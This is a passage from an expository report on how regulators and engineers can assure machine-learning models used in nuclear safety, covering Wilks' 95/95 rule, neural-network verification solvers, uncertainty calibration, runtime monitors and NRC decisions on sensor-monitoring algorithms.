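Nuclear engineers know the first row of the table as the Wilks rule. An analyst runs an accident simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. Each run has a 95 percent chance of falling below the 95th percentile of the output, so the chance that all 59 do is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 percent. The largest result is therefore above the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence. If that result is within the safety limit, the analyst has met a 95/95 criterion without knowing the shape of the output's distribution. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological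 contamination* (2017), the German safety institute GRS brought the formula into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

Wilks' formula usually gives a conservative estimate. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tests it on a case where the true 95th percentile was 1.645. The estimate from 59 runs was 2.313, about 41 percent too high.

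A safety bound based on the highest result from a set of runs is also easy to abuse. Pál and Makai point out in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the analysis can easily produce a higher maximum. It can just as easily produce a lower one. The maximum of a single set of 59 runs has a 4.8 percent chance of falling below the 95th percentile, but if an applicant ran ten sets and submitted the lowest maximum, the chance would be 39 percent. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them before the analyst starts.

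The 59 runs cover uncertainty in the inputs but do not test whether the simulation is right. This matters more once a fast surrogate replaces the simulation. An analyst can run a surrogate a million times and estimate its 95th percentile almost exactly, but if the surrogate is 10 percent too low in the worst accidents, so is the percentile. Someone still has to compare the surrogate with the original simulation, and the table above gives the number of comparisons.

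### A proposed statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning this kind of testing into a certificate that regulators could require before a system is used. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare up to a stated strength. The developer must then show that the system meets that target.

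The test uses a program called RoMA, which does not need access to the network's weights. RoMA repeatedly adds random disturbances to one input and records the network's highest score for any wrong answer each time. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's target.

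RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true failure rates on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, which are small enough for an exact calculation. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl also use a car's automatic braking system as an example, with a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measurements for it.

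Agreement to within 1 percent is little comfort when the target is one in a billion. On a normal curve, that probability lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a small departure from the assumed shape can change the answer many times over. The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1 is within $t$ of the true value, on the side that matters, with confidence $1-\alpha$ if

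$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}.$$

For a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, $n$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. The method is realistic for margins like 1 percent, which requires about 23,000 images.

The certificate also depends on the range of disturbances the authority chooses. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian whenever glare adds more than 6 units of brightness. Its failure rate is zero if the range is 0 to 5 units, but 40 percent if the range is 0 to 10 and every value is equally likely. Since gRoMA samples only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance is added, a network that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect light could still pass. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may overlook a narrow region of dangerous failures, and they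 leave explainability and unfamiliar inputs to other rules.

### Proving that no input breaks a rule

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those that random tests would almost never hit. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Developers built a prototype that replaced the system's advice table, which took up about 2 gigabytes, with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

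Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, that would only put the failure probability below about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a solver that searches a region of inputs for one that breaks a stated rule. If the solver can show that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in that region.

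The networks use units that replace negative numbers with zero, so each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard method can find a violation or rule one out. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to try. Katz and colleagues' solver delays fixing each unit's state for as long as possible. Often, once it had fixed about a tenth of the units, the limits it had computed determined the rest.

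Many current solvers calculate bounds and split the region only where the bounds are too loose. The two-unit network from earlier, $y = \max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1)$, is small enough to check by hand. Take the rule that $y$ is never negative for $x$ between 0 and 1.5:

| Range of $x$ | First term | Second term, before doubling | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 |
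| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

The bounds for the whole range allow negative values, so they don't prove the rule. After a split at $x=1$, the bounds for each half satisfy the rule, which proves it for every number in the range. If the range extended to $x=3$, the solver would find a counterexample there, $y=-1$, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

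Katz and colleagues checked ten rules for ACAS Xu. One was that the networks never advise "no action" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and it held for all 42 networks they checked. Another, about distant and slower aircraft, held for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. A third rule failed because the solver found an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

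One of the rules turned out to be too strict. It required that "no action" never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and 35 networks broke it. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. The solver correctly identified the violations, but people still had to decide whether they were dangerous.

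### What solvers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Solvers have become much faster. An annual competition still includes the 186 ACAS Xu checks, which originally took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a time limit of 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. For the largest, an image classifier, the rules cover only small changes to the pixels of particular images, a tiny part of what the network might see.

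Size is less of an obstacle for many engineering models. A critical heat flux network with five inputs and five layers of 64 units is about as large as an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and 300 units. If the heat flux network uses the same kind of unit, a proof over its whole permitted input range looks realistic. A developer could try to prove that the prediction is never negative, that it always falls as steam content rises, or that it never changes by more than a stated amount over a small step in pressure.

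The competition already includes rules of this sort. Collins Aerospace supplied networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. Some rules require the prediction to stay stable, or to move in the right direction, when sensor readings shift from a given starting point. Others require it to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs are within stated limits. Another set of tasks checks how badly a network's plan for power flows in an electricity grid could break physical and operating limits.

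However, a solver cannot prove that a critical heat flux prediction is close to the true value, because nobody has a formula for the true value to check it against. A network whose predictions were all 40 percent too high could pass all three proofs suggested above. ACAS Xu was easier in this respect because the original table provided the right answers.

Solvers can also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they include networks with deliberately hidden violations to catch false proofs. Two researchers built the second-placed tool in two months, with an AI model writing most of the code, so writing a solver no longer takes years. A regulator could reasonably ask for the same result from two independent solvers. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the installed program rounds its numbers. Proving a slightly stricter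 rule than necessary leaves room for rounding errors. A solver also needs the network's weights, so a supplier who keeps them secret can offer only tests.

### Keeping a model close to its data

Developers can limit the damage from unknown errors by not using a model on cases far from its training data. Checking each input separately against its training range misses combinations that are absent from the data, such as low pressure with high flow. Measuring the distance to the nearest training case catches these combinations, because no training case is close to them.

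Walker and colleagues tried this on three and a half years of readings from a condensate pump at a nuclear plant. They trained models to predict the temperature of the motor's winding, using only readings in which the water warmed by 15 degrees Fahrenheit or less, and tested them on the 972 readings above that. A separate program, trained to recognize normal readings, flagged 94 percent of the test readings as unusual. The table gives the share of true temperatures that fell inside each model's 95 percent range. Distance is the largest gap on any one input, in standard deviations, between a reading and its nearest neighbour in the training data. The last three columns show versions of support vector regression.

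| Distance | Random forest | Linear | Polynomial | Radial basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 43% | 35% | 53% | 18% |
| 5–10 | 11% | 5% | 99% | 14% |
| 10–15 | 25% | 12% | 100% | 8% |
| Over 15 | 4% | 12% | 100% | 0% |

Three of the four models were badly overconfident far from the data. The polynomial model's ranges contained 100 percent of the readings only because they were too wide to be useful. The radial basis model predicted nearly the same temperature for all the most distant readings, with a narrow range around it.

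Even the nearest group did poorly, so a limit of five standard deviations would be far too loose here. A developer has to find the distance at which errors start to grow, which requires some test data from outside the training domain. The measure also weights every input equally, so it raises a false alarm when there is a large gap in an input that hardly affects the prediction, and may miss a small gap in one that strongly affects it.

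### Whether a Gaussian process knows what it doesn't know

A Gaussian process gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and this estimate normally grows with distance from the data. Graziani and Ngom (2025) argue in *Kernel Model Validation* that such estimates have little value until someone has established how they are calibrated. For a calibrated model, about 95 percent of new measurements fall inside its 95 percent ranges.

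The kernel can ruin this. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, examine the most popular one, the bell-shaped $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$. They prove that for $n$ noise-free measurements anywhere in an interval of length $b-a$, the variance throughout the interval is at most

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(b-a)}{\ell}\right)^{2n}\frac{1}{n!}.$$

The formula does not depend on where the measurements are taken. If ten measurements all lie in the first tenth of an interval as long as the length-scale $\ell$, the bound is 0.0006 of the prior variance, even at the far end. Under a rougher kernel, $\exp(-|x-x'|/\ell)$, the variance at the far end is $1-e^{-1.8}$, or 0.83, of the prior variance.

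Using the bell-shaped kernel means assuming that the function is so smooth that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. This assumption does not hold for boiling. Fitting the length-scale to the data doesn't solve the problem, because a shorter length-scale makes the variance shrink more slowly everywhere, not only where data are missing. Karvonen and Oates recommend kernels from the less smooth Matérn family as a default, but several popular software packages still use the bell-shaped one unless the user changes it. A reviewer should ask which kernel the developer used and why.

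A more accurate model can still give less reliable uncertainty ranges. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), models with bell-shaped kernels predicted a simple test system more accurately than one with a Matérn kernel, but their 95 percent ranges contained only about 34 percent of the test points. The Matérn model's ranges contained 74.5 percent, also well short of the target.

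Developers can correct the ranges using held-back measurements. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024) studies one family of methods for this. In a simple version based on the 59-run rule, developers divide the size of the model's error by its stated standard deviation for each of 59 held-back measurements, then take the largest ratio. If the largest ratio is 4.5, a range of 4.5 standard deviations either side of the prediction will cover at least 95 percent of new cases, with 95 percent confidence.

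This method works with any kernel, but only for cases like the held-back ones, and only on average. For example, the ranges could be too wide at high flow and much too narrow at low flow. They may also be wider than a correct model would need, in which case the operator loses power.

### Monitors and physical limits

When a model runs alongside a plant, a program can compare the model's predictions with what happens next. *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) describes two monitors for a system that recommends actions to reactor operators. One checks whether current conditions resemble the data used to train the system's neural networks. The other compares the reactor's predicted and actual states at set times after each recommendation. If the difference is too large, or the reactor has moved outside the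 conditions in the training data, the system signals the operator to shut the reactor down.

The comparison is not fully independent, because sensors cannot measure the peak temperature of the fuel and another neural network has to estimate it from other readings. If the predicting and estimating networks make the same mistake, their results will match and the monitor will miss the error. A monitor also needs time to act and a safe state to fall back on, such as a reactor shutdown. This kind of monitoring cannot check a calculation submitted for a licence, because there is no later measurement to compare it with.

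In a design calculation, a physical formula or an established table can limit the harm from a wrong prediction. For example, a company might commit to using the network's critical heat flux only up to 10 percent above the table's value. If the table gives 1.8 megawatts per square metre and the network predicts 2.6, the calculation uses 1.98. Because no network error can raise the result above that limit, the reviewer mainly has to judge the table, whose errors are familiar. In exchange, the company gives up some of the network's accuracy. The limit will not help if the table and the network both rely on the same faulty measurements, which is why defence in depth calls for independent barriers.

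Collision avoidance allows a stronger check because the correct advice is already known and stored in a table. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes a hybrid called Safety Net, which uses neural networks to compress this table but guarantees that the system still returns the correct advice.

### Faults that nobody thought to specify

The main objection to these checks is that they cover only what somebody thought to check. Somebody has to give the solver a rule, choose the test conditions, and list the inputs for a distance measure. According to the same 2025 paper on aviation, a description of the conditions in which a system may operate is complete only if it leaves out nothing relevant to safety. No calculation can confirm that a description meets this standard.

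Explanations have sometimes shown engineers what to test. At Salem, attribution charts suggested that a model was using a bearing temperature to infer the season. Tests at Salem would not have exposed this, because the season did predict blockages there. An engineer who suspects the problem can check for it decisively by testing the model on data from a plant where debris peaks at another time of year.

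The four faults proposed earlier for a trial with reviewers show where each approach is strong:

| Fault in a critical heat flux model | Tests on held-back data | Solver | Distance check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs reveal the answer through the energy balance | Miss it, and errors look unusually small | Misses it unless someone writes a rule for it | Misses it | May reveal it |
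| One laboratory's results are 10 percent too high | Catch it only if other laboratories tested similar conditions | Misses it | Misses it | A list of influential measurements may reveal it |
| Predictions jump between two pressures | Catch it only if a test falls near the jump | Catches it, given a rule against jumps | Misses it | A detailed response curve may reveal it |
| No data at low pressure and high flow | Miss it | Catches only predictions that break a rule | Catches it | Unlikely to reveal it |

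The first row gives the objection its strongest support. A model that works out the heat flux from the energy balance would easily pass a test on held-back measurements, because those measurements came from experiments in which boiling had already reached its limit. A test that resembled real use would expose the problem at once, because the safety ratio would come out as 1 everywhere in the reactor.

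Explanations are less dependable for finding such faults than the table may suggest. For example, heat maps did not reliably reveal the blurred backgrounds in the planted-flaw experiments. A reviewer can also find missing questions by reading the list of inputs, asking how the laboratories made their measurements, or running the model in a full reactor calculation. The reviewer still needs a test, a proof or a measurement to settle any suspicion, however it arises.

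## What regulators decided when such models were submitted

The best-documented precedent began in 1998, when the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research consortium for electricity companies, asked the NRC to let nuclear plants calibrate their safety sensors less often. Between calibrations, the plants would rely on software that predicts what each sensor should read. One of the two prediction methods EPRI submitted works much like a Gaussian process. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints the NRC staff's evaluation, including their reasons for each condition.

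### A request to calibrate sensors less often

A reactor has several redundant sensors for each quantity that can trigger an emergency shutdown, such as the pressure of the cooling water. Sensors drift, so technicians had to calibrate each one at every refuelling by feeding it known inputs and checking its output. Most of these calibrations turned out to be unnecessary. Researchers at the University of Tennessee wrote the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, whose first volume appeared in 2006. It cites studies in which fewer than 5 percent of the 50 to 150 instrument channels calibrated needed correction. Calibrating each channel typically cost \$900 to \$2,000. Calibration also exposes workers to radiation, and they may misadjust a sensor that was working correctly. A sensor that fails soon after a refuelling may go unnoticed until the next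 one.

EPRI proposed that technicians calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group at every refuelling, plus any the software had flagged. In a group of four, with two years between refuellings, a sensor could go up to eight years without calibration. Every three months, plant staff would run the software on recorded data, on a separate computer that had no control over the reactor.

The software subtracts its prediction from each reading. If the difference is small, the sensor stays in service. If the difference exceeds a first limit, technicians calibrate the sensor at the next refuelling. If it exceeds a second limit, the operator must declare the sensor inoperable at once.

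### Three ways to predict a reading

The simplest prediction is the average of the redundant sensors. If four of them read 100.0, 100.1, 99.9 and 102.0, the average is 100.5 and the last sensor deviates from it by 1.5. The averaging method that EPRI submitted also leaves out readings that disagree with the rest. Here that makes the average 100.0 and the deviation 2.0, which a reviewer can check with a calculator.

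EPRI's second method was the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), from Argonne National Laboratory. It stores a selection of past plant states, each a list of simultaneous readings from many different sensors, and compares the current readings with them. The prediction is a weighted sum of the stored states:

$$\hat x = A\,(A^{\top} \otimes A)^{-1}(A^{\top} \otimes x).$$

Here $x$ lists the current readings, each column of $A$ is a stored state, and $\otimes$ works like matrix multiplication but measures similarity. If the similarity function is a Gaussian kernel, this is the formula for a Gaussian process's mean, with the stored states as both the inputs and the measured values. But MSET alone gives no variance.

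In a small invented case, three sensors all read 0 in one stored state and 1 in another, and the similarity of two states a distance $d$ apart is $\exp(-d^2/2)$:

| Situation | Readings | Prediction for each sensor | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stored state, all sensors healthy | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Same state, third sensor has drifted | 1, 1, 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.33 |
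| New plant state, all sensors healthy | 2, 2, 2 | 0.23 | 1.77, 1.77, 1.77 |

In the second row, the method identifies the faulty sensor, although the fault also slightly shifts the predictions for the healthy sensors. In the third row, the plant has moved outside the training domain, and the method wrongly flags every sensor.

Neural networks competed with MSET, but EPRI's submission did not include them. For sensors, developers used auto-associative networks, which learn to reproduce their inputs. The middle layer of such a network has far fewer units than there are sensors, so the network must compress the readings into a few numbers and rebuild them all from those. Readings from a healthy plant depend on a few underlying conditions, such as power level, so the network can rebuild them closely. When a sensor drifts, its reading no longer fits the pattern, and the network replaces it with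 a value closer to normal.

These methods differ in how much a reviewer can follow. A program can list the stored data used for an MSET prediction, as it can for a Gaussian process, but MSET's original similarity functions and its procedure for choosing which data to store were proprietary. According to the NRC review, neural networks trained from different random starting weights can produce similar predictions on the training data but noticeably different ones on new data.

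The more complicated methods have one safety advantage over averaging. In 1987, oil slowly leaked out of a group of redundant pressure transmitters at the Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut, and all of them drifted in the same direction. MSET and neural networks can detect such a fault because they also compare pressure with other quantities, whereas an average drifts with its sensors. The University of Tennessee researchers knew of no other case of this kind, so the advantage may rarely matter.

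### The decision of July 2000

The NRC staff first listed the drawbacks of monitoring compared with calibration. Monitoring checks a sensor only at the plant's normal operating point, whereas calibration covers the whole range, including the value that triggers a shutdown. Monitoring also compares the sensor with a calculated estimate, which is less accurate than a calibrated input and not traceable to a national standard. Technicians would also inspect the sensors less often.

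EPRI replied that the staff should judge the whole arrangement rather than each function separately, because more frequent checks would make up for a less accurate reference. It had also studied about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants. Sensors were as likely to drift up as down, redundant sensors showed no tendency to drift together, and no failure had occurred that monitoring would have missed. These findings are about sensors, so they support the idea of monitoring but do not show that any particular algorithm works.

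*Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report* (Olshan, 2000) records that EPRI presented MSET to the NRC staff in February 2000, when three reactors were using it. EPRI asked the staff to approve only the general concept and to leave the wording of licence changes for later. Representatives of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina told the staff of overwhelming benefits from eight years of monitoring. According to the NRC review, however, the plant had used averaging. The longest operating record presented to the staff therefore came from the simplest method, but the approval that followed covered methods of any complexity.

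The staff accepted the concept on 24 July 2000. They wrote that they "did not review, and [do] not endorse, either of the two algorithms", and that many algorithms could be suitable, so each plant should choose its own. A plant that wanted longer calibration intervals would need a licence amendment, and its application would have to address 14 requirements wherever they applied. These bear most directly on opacity and uncertainty:

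| Requirement | What the plant must do, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| 1 | Put numerical bounds on every uncertainty in the predictions and allow for them in the limits |
| 3 | Use an algorithm that can tell a change in the plant from drift in a sensor, or compensate with procedures |
| 6 | Set the first limit so that, at the 95/95 level, a sensor within it has drifted no more than the safety calculations assume |
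| 8 | State in the licence conditions how large a deviation makes a sensor inoperable |
| 10 | Confirm that defence in depth against instrument failure remains |
| 12 | Apply nuclear quality-assurance rules to the algorithm, and verify and validate the software |
| 13 | Control changes to the software and algorithm |
| 14 | Test all functions with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check |

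The others cover matters such as electrical isolation, sensors unsuitable for monitoring, and an extra allowance for checking a sensor at only one operating point.

None of the 14 requires an account of how the algorithm reached a prediction. The staff did not need one partly because the arrangement limited the harm from a bad prediction. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor per group at each refuelling, operators would still compare redundant readings every shift, and no sensor would go more than eight years without calibration. If the algorithm missed a drifting sensor, technicians would repair it later, but operators would still have readings from the other sensors.

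Requirement 14 is the closest the staff came to testing the algorithm, and its value depends on the simulated signals. A test with one drifting sensor at full power would not reveal the false alarms in the third row of the MSET example.

### How a model's uncertainty narrows the limits

The first requirement has a practical consequence that the NRC review works out. A plant's safety calculations already allow for some drift and calibration error in each sensor. If $a$ is that combined allowance, $u_m$ the uncertainty of the model's prediction and $u_p$ the extra allowance for checking at one operating point, the second limit is

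$$L = \sqrt{a^2 - u_m^2 - u_p^2}.$$

Take an allowance of 1.5 percent of the sensor's range and an extra allowance of 0.25 percent. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a sensor drifts steadily by 0.5 percent a year:

| Model uncertainty | Limit on the deviation | Time until the sensor reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.39% | 2.8 years |
| 1.0% | 1.09% | 2.2 years |
| 1.4% | 0.48% | about 1 year |
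| 1.5% | none possible | – |

A less precise model therefore requires the operator to act sooner, which costs the plant money but does not reduce safety. The least precise model in the table is useless for monitoring, because even a deviation of zero would not show that the sensor was within its allowance.

This works only if the stated uncertainty is right. If a model's true uncertainty is 1.4 percent but its developer reports 0.5 percent, the limit will be almost three times too wide. The regulator can leave the choice of algorithm to the plant, but someone still has to check how the plant calculated $u_m$, and that calculation depends on the algorithm.

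### What a licence review would have to understand

The University of Tennessee researchers reached the same conclusion. Under their approach, anyone reviewing a plant's application must understand the technical details of its technique to judge whether it meets the requirements. This is consistent with the 2000 decision, which postponed the question until a plant applied. The views in a contractor's report are not necessarily the NRC's, but the agency also writes in the foreword that it expects a plant to provide "a complete description and justification" of its method.

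They mostly meant understanding the model's assumptions and uncertainty, and much less why it made a particular prediction. The most important assumption is that the training data are free of faults. If a sensor had already drifted when the plant recorded the data, the model treats the drift as normal and may flag the sensor after technicians have corrected it. Just two bad data points visibly distorted one model's predictions of a liquid level. The data must also cover all the conditions in which the plant will operate, which can change with the season or after a repair.

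A plant can calculate the uncertainty with a formula that gives a range for each prediction, or by building hundreds of models from slightly different versions of the data and measuring how much their predictions vary. The second method produces an average for the conditions in the data. If the plant moves outside those conditions, the formula's range widens as it should, but the average stays the same. In 2006 the second method was also impractical for neural networks except on small problems, because each network took minutes or hours to train.

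Both methods have trouble with bias, a consistent error in one direction, because measuring it requires the true value and a plant has only sensor readings. Analysts therefore filter noise out of the readings and treat the result as the true value. The filter used for MSET assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, which the University of Tennessee researchers say may not hold. The filter also cannot remove a steady drift that was in the data from the start.

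EPRI's project shows how much work this involves. By December 2002 EPRI had chosen MSET as its preferred method, but it reported that Argonne was still working on the uncertainty analysis. The finished analysis gave very small uncertainties, but it covered only MSET models with data from V.C. Summer. In 2004 the software's supplier replaced MSET with a similar algorithm because of an intellectual property dispute. The uncertainty results no longer applied, and the software's verification documents described an obsolete version. A plant that wanted to use the new version would have needed new evidence, even though the NRC's approval of the concept was unaffected.

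The second volume of the NRC review, published in May 2008, compares neural networks, MSET and a more standard kernel method. It concludes that if a model's uncertainty is unknown, nobody can have confidence in its predictions, and using it to extend calibration intervals is pointless. The third volume, from August 2008, tests the main assumptions in case studies. The NRC contractors trained models on data with outliers, stuck sensors and drifted sensors, and gave them inputs from outside the training domain. A reviewer could ask an applicant to run the same tests.

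### What the plants did next

The approval led to few applications at first. In 2005 V.C. Summer intended to apply for longer intervals. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona had a version of MSET on all three reactors. The system had detected a failed temperature sensor and a failing pump seal, but the plant's owner had not decided whether applying was worth the cost. In 2008 the last volume of the NRC review described American plants as only recently ready to apply. It is unclear whether any plant later obtained longer intervals with MSET or a neural network.

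Simple averaging had more success with regulators. The NRC review reports that Électricité de France, with its regulator's approval, had introduced monitoring at all 54 of its nuclear stations using a method very similar to EPRI's averaging. The Sizewell B plant in England also used averaging. The University of Tennessee researchers suggested that regulators might come to prefer such methods because they are easier to understand.

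Cost may explain the slow start as well as opacity does. Counting only the savings from fewer calibrations, an EPRI guide estimated that monitoring would pay for itself in 5 to 10 years, or possibly never, depending on how many sensors qualified. A plant could therefore have good reason not to apply even if it expected the NRC to approve.

### Averaging returns in 2021

In July 2020, Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation submitted a new general method for monitoring sensors to the NRC. It covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters. The software averages the readings of redundant transmitters and flags any transmitter that deviates too far from the average. In the *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), NRC staff found that plants could use the method instead of calibrating transmitters at fixed intervals if they completed five plant-specific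 tasks.

This time the staff reviewed the method itself, and most of their questions were about transmitters. They considered 35 ways a transmitter can fail, of which drift monitoring can identify 31, and examined the other four separately. They also asked about a known weakness of averaging, which can't detect a whole group drifting together. The company compared monitoring with later calibrations for hundreds of transmitters and found no group that had drifted together. The method also includes a backstop, a maximum period within which technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group. MSET or a neural network might have detected a shared drift directly, but the backstop protects against it without adding a model that is harder to review.

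Sizewell B provided the strongest evidence, because for a time the plant both monitored its transmitters and calibrated them by hand:

| Result | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and calibration agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged a transmitter that calibration found acceptable | 17.7% |
| Calibration found a fault that monitoring had missed | 0.5% |

The last figure could mean that monitoring missed few of the faults or many of them, because these shares don't show how many transmitters were actually faulty. If calibration found faults in 10 percent of cases, monitoring missed one fault in 20, but if it found them in only 1 percent, monitoring missed half. A reviewer could calculate the share missed by asking for the number of faults that calibration found. The company argued that the misses were acceptable because technicians would have made more mistakes in ordinary calibrations.

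The five tasks again deal more with how a plant uses the method than with how the method calculates its result. For example, a plant must explain how it will apply the backstop, and must initially attribute any error to the transmitter, even though other equipment in the circuit could be the cause. The staff could ask so little about the algorithm because it takes an average, which is easy to follow.

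### Calculating a reactor's power in 2023

The next case concerned a more complicated calculation, though still not a learned model. A reactor's licence sets its maximum power, but the operator can only estimate the actual power from measurements. Safety analyses traditionally allowed for a 2 percent error, so the operator of a reactor licensed for 3,500 megawatts had to show that it was safe at 3,570. If a better estimate reduces the error to 0.6 percent, or 21 megawatts, the operator can ask to run at 3,549 megawatts without changing the safety analysis.

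The uncertainty comes mainly from the flow and temperature of the water entering the steam system. Many plants have reduced it by installing a more accurate flow meter. EPRI proposed a method called data validation and reconciliation, which instead combines the readings of instruments that the plant already has. It adjusts the readings as little as possible, measured against their uncertainties, until they satisfy known physical laws:

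$$\min_{\hat y} \sum_i \left(\frac{\hat y_i - y_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to the balances of mass and energy,}$$

where $y_i$ is a reading, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation and $\hat y_i$ the adjusted value.

The NRC review had already shown how this can go wrong. A pipe carrying a flow of 2 splits into two branches carrying 1 each, but the meter on one branch has drifted and reads 1.2:

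| Meter | True flow | Reading | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pipe | 2 | 2.0 | 2.07 |
| First branch | 1 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| Second branch | 1 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The adjusted values balance, but the errors now add up to 0.27 instead of 0.2 because the method has spread one meter's fault over all three. The stated uncertainty also shrinks. If each meter has a standard deviation of 0.02, the method gives the first branch a 95 percent range of about 1.10 to 1.17, well above the true flow of 1. The original imbalance shows that at least one meter is wrong, but the three corrections are equal in size, so they do not identify which. A reviewer can work all this out by hand because every step is visible, but this transparency does not make the method more accurate.

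The NRC staff reviewed the proposal for two and a half years and sent EPRI two rounds of questions. In *Final Safety Evaluation Associated for EPRI Technical Report 3002018337*, James (2023) informed EPRI that the staff accepted the method for determining a reactor's power and its uncertainty, provided that plants satisfy all 11 conditions. The staff asked what could go wrong, how likely it was, what the consequences would be, and what would follow if their answers were wrong. They also worked through an example with redundant flow meters in an appendix. They examined the equations, the treatment of uncertainty and the effect of errors on safety, whereas in 2000 they had accepted a concept without examining its algorithms.

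### How far these precedents reach

The early evaluations still influence the NRC. A September 2025 presentation, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), cited the 2000 decision and the later contractors' review as "previous evaluations" of machine learning that inform requirements for modern uses of AI. That description overstates the 2000 decision. The staff approved the use of predictions to monitor sensors and set requirements for any algorithm a plant might choose, but they never evaluated the machine learning.

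An applicant with a neural network for critical heat flux could reuse parts of the 14 requirements, such as numerical bounds on uncertainty and control over software changes. The justification for leaving the algorithm unreviewed would be much harder to reuse. When software misjudges a sensor, a technician with a calibrated source can find the error at a later refuelling, but there may be no measurement that reveals a network's overprediction of critical heat flux in a rare accident before the accident happens. In both later cases, the applicant proposed a method that reviewers could follow step by step, so neither approval shows that the NRC would accept an opaque model in the same role.

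These cases also do not show whether opacity keeps learned models out of licensing. A company may choose a simpler model or never apply because it expects a long review, or it may drop the idea because it would save too little money. None of these choices produces a regulatory decision. The records also do not show how much explanations matter, since the NRC's decision in 2000 did not depend on them. To find out, researchers would have to ask companies which models they had considered and why they abandoned them, or watch regulators review mock applications in a sandbox.

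## What regulators' guidance and trial exercises concluded

Regulators have begun working through mock applications with industry. In these exercises, called sandboxes, they draft a safety case together, look for its weak points and discuss what evidence would fix them. The results are expert judgements, and ONR states that its own findings are not formal regulatory positions. None of the exercises tested whether reviewers would reject a faulty model. The results do indicate what experienced people would want to see in an application, and an explanation of the model is seldom their top priority.

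### A mock safety case for plant inspection, 2023

ONR and the Environment Agency ran the first nuclear sandbox over eight months in 2023 and reported on it in *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, named after the grant that funded the work. A panel from industry and universities chose two applications: a robot handling radioactive material in a sealed glovebox, and a model that would help find defects in a plant's structure. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, detect about 90 percent of such defects. The model could serve as an adviser, which would recommend places to inspect, or as a supervisor, which could also exclude places from inspection altogether.

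The safety consultancy Adelard drafted a mock case to start the discussion. Its top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Four further claims supported this:

- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
- A system that satisfies them is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
- The system meets the requirements at the start.
- It will go on meeting them.

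None of these claims is about explanation, though an explanation could be evidence for any of them. The second is easy to overlook. A critical heat flux model that exploits the energy balance could meet a requirement for low error on held-out data, so a reviewer would have to notice that the requirement itself is flawed.

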